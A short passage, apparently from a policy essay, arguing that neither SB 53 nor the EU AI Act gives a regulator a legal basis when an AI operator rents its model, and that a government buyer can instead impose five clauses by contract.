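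The authority would also need a legal basis for all this. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models provides one when the operator rents its model. A regulator would have to wait for new legislation or find the power in existing health or data protection law. A government department buying the service can instead put the five clauses in the contract.
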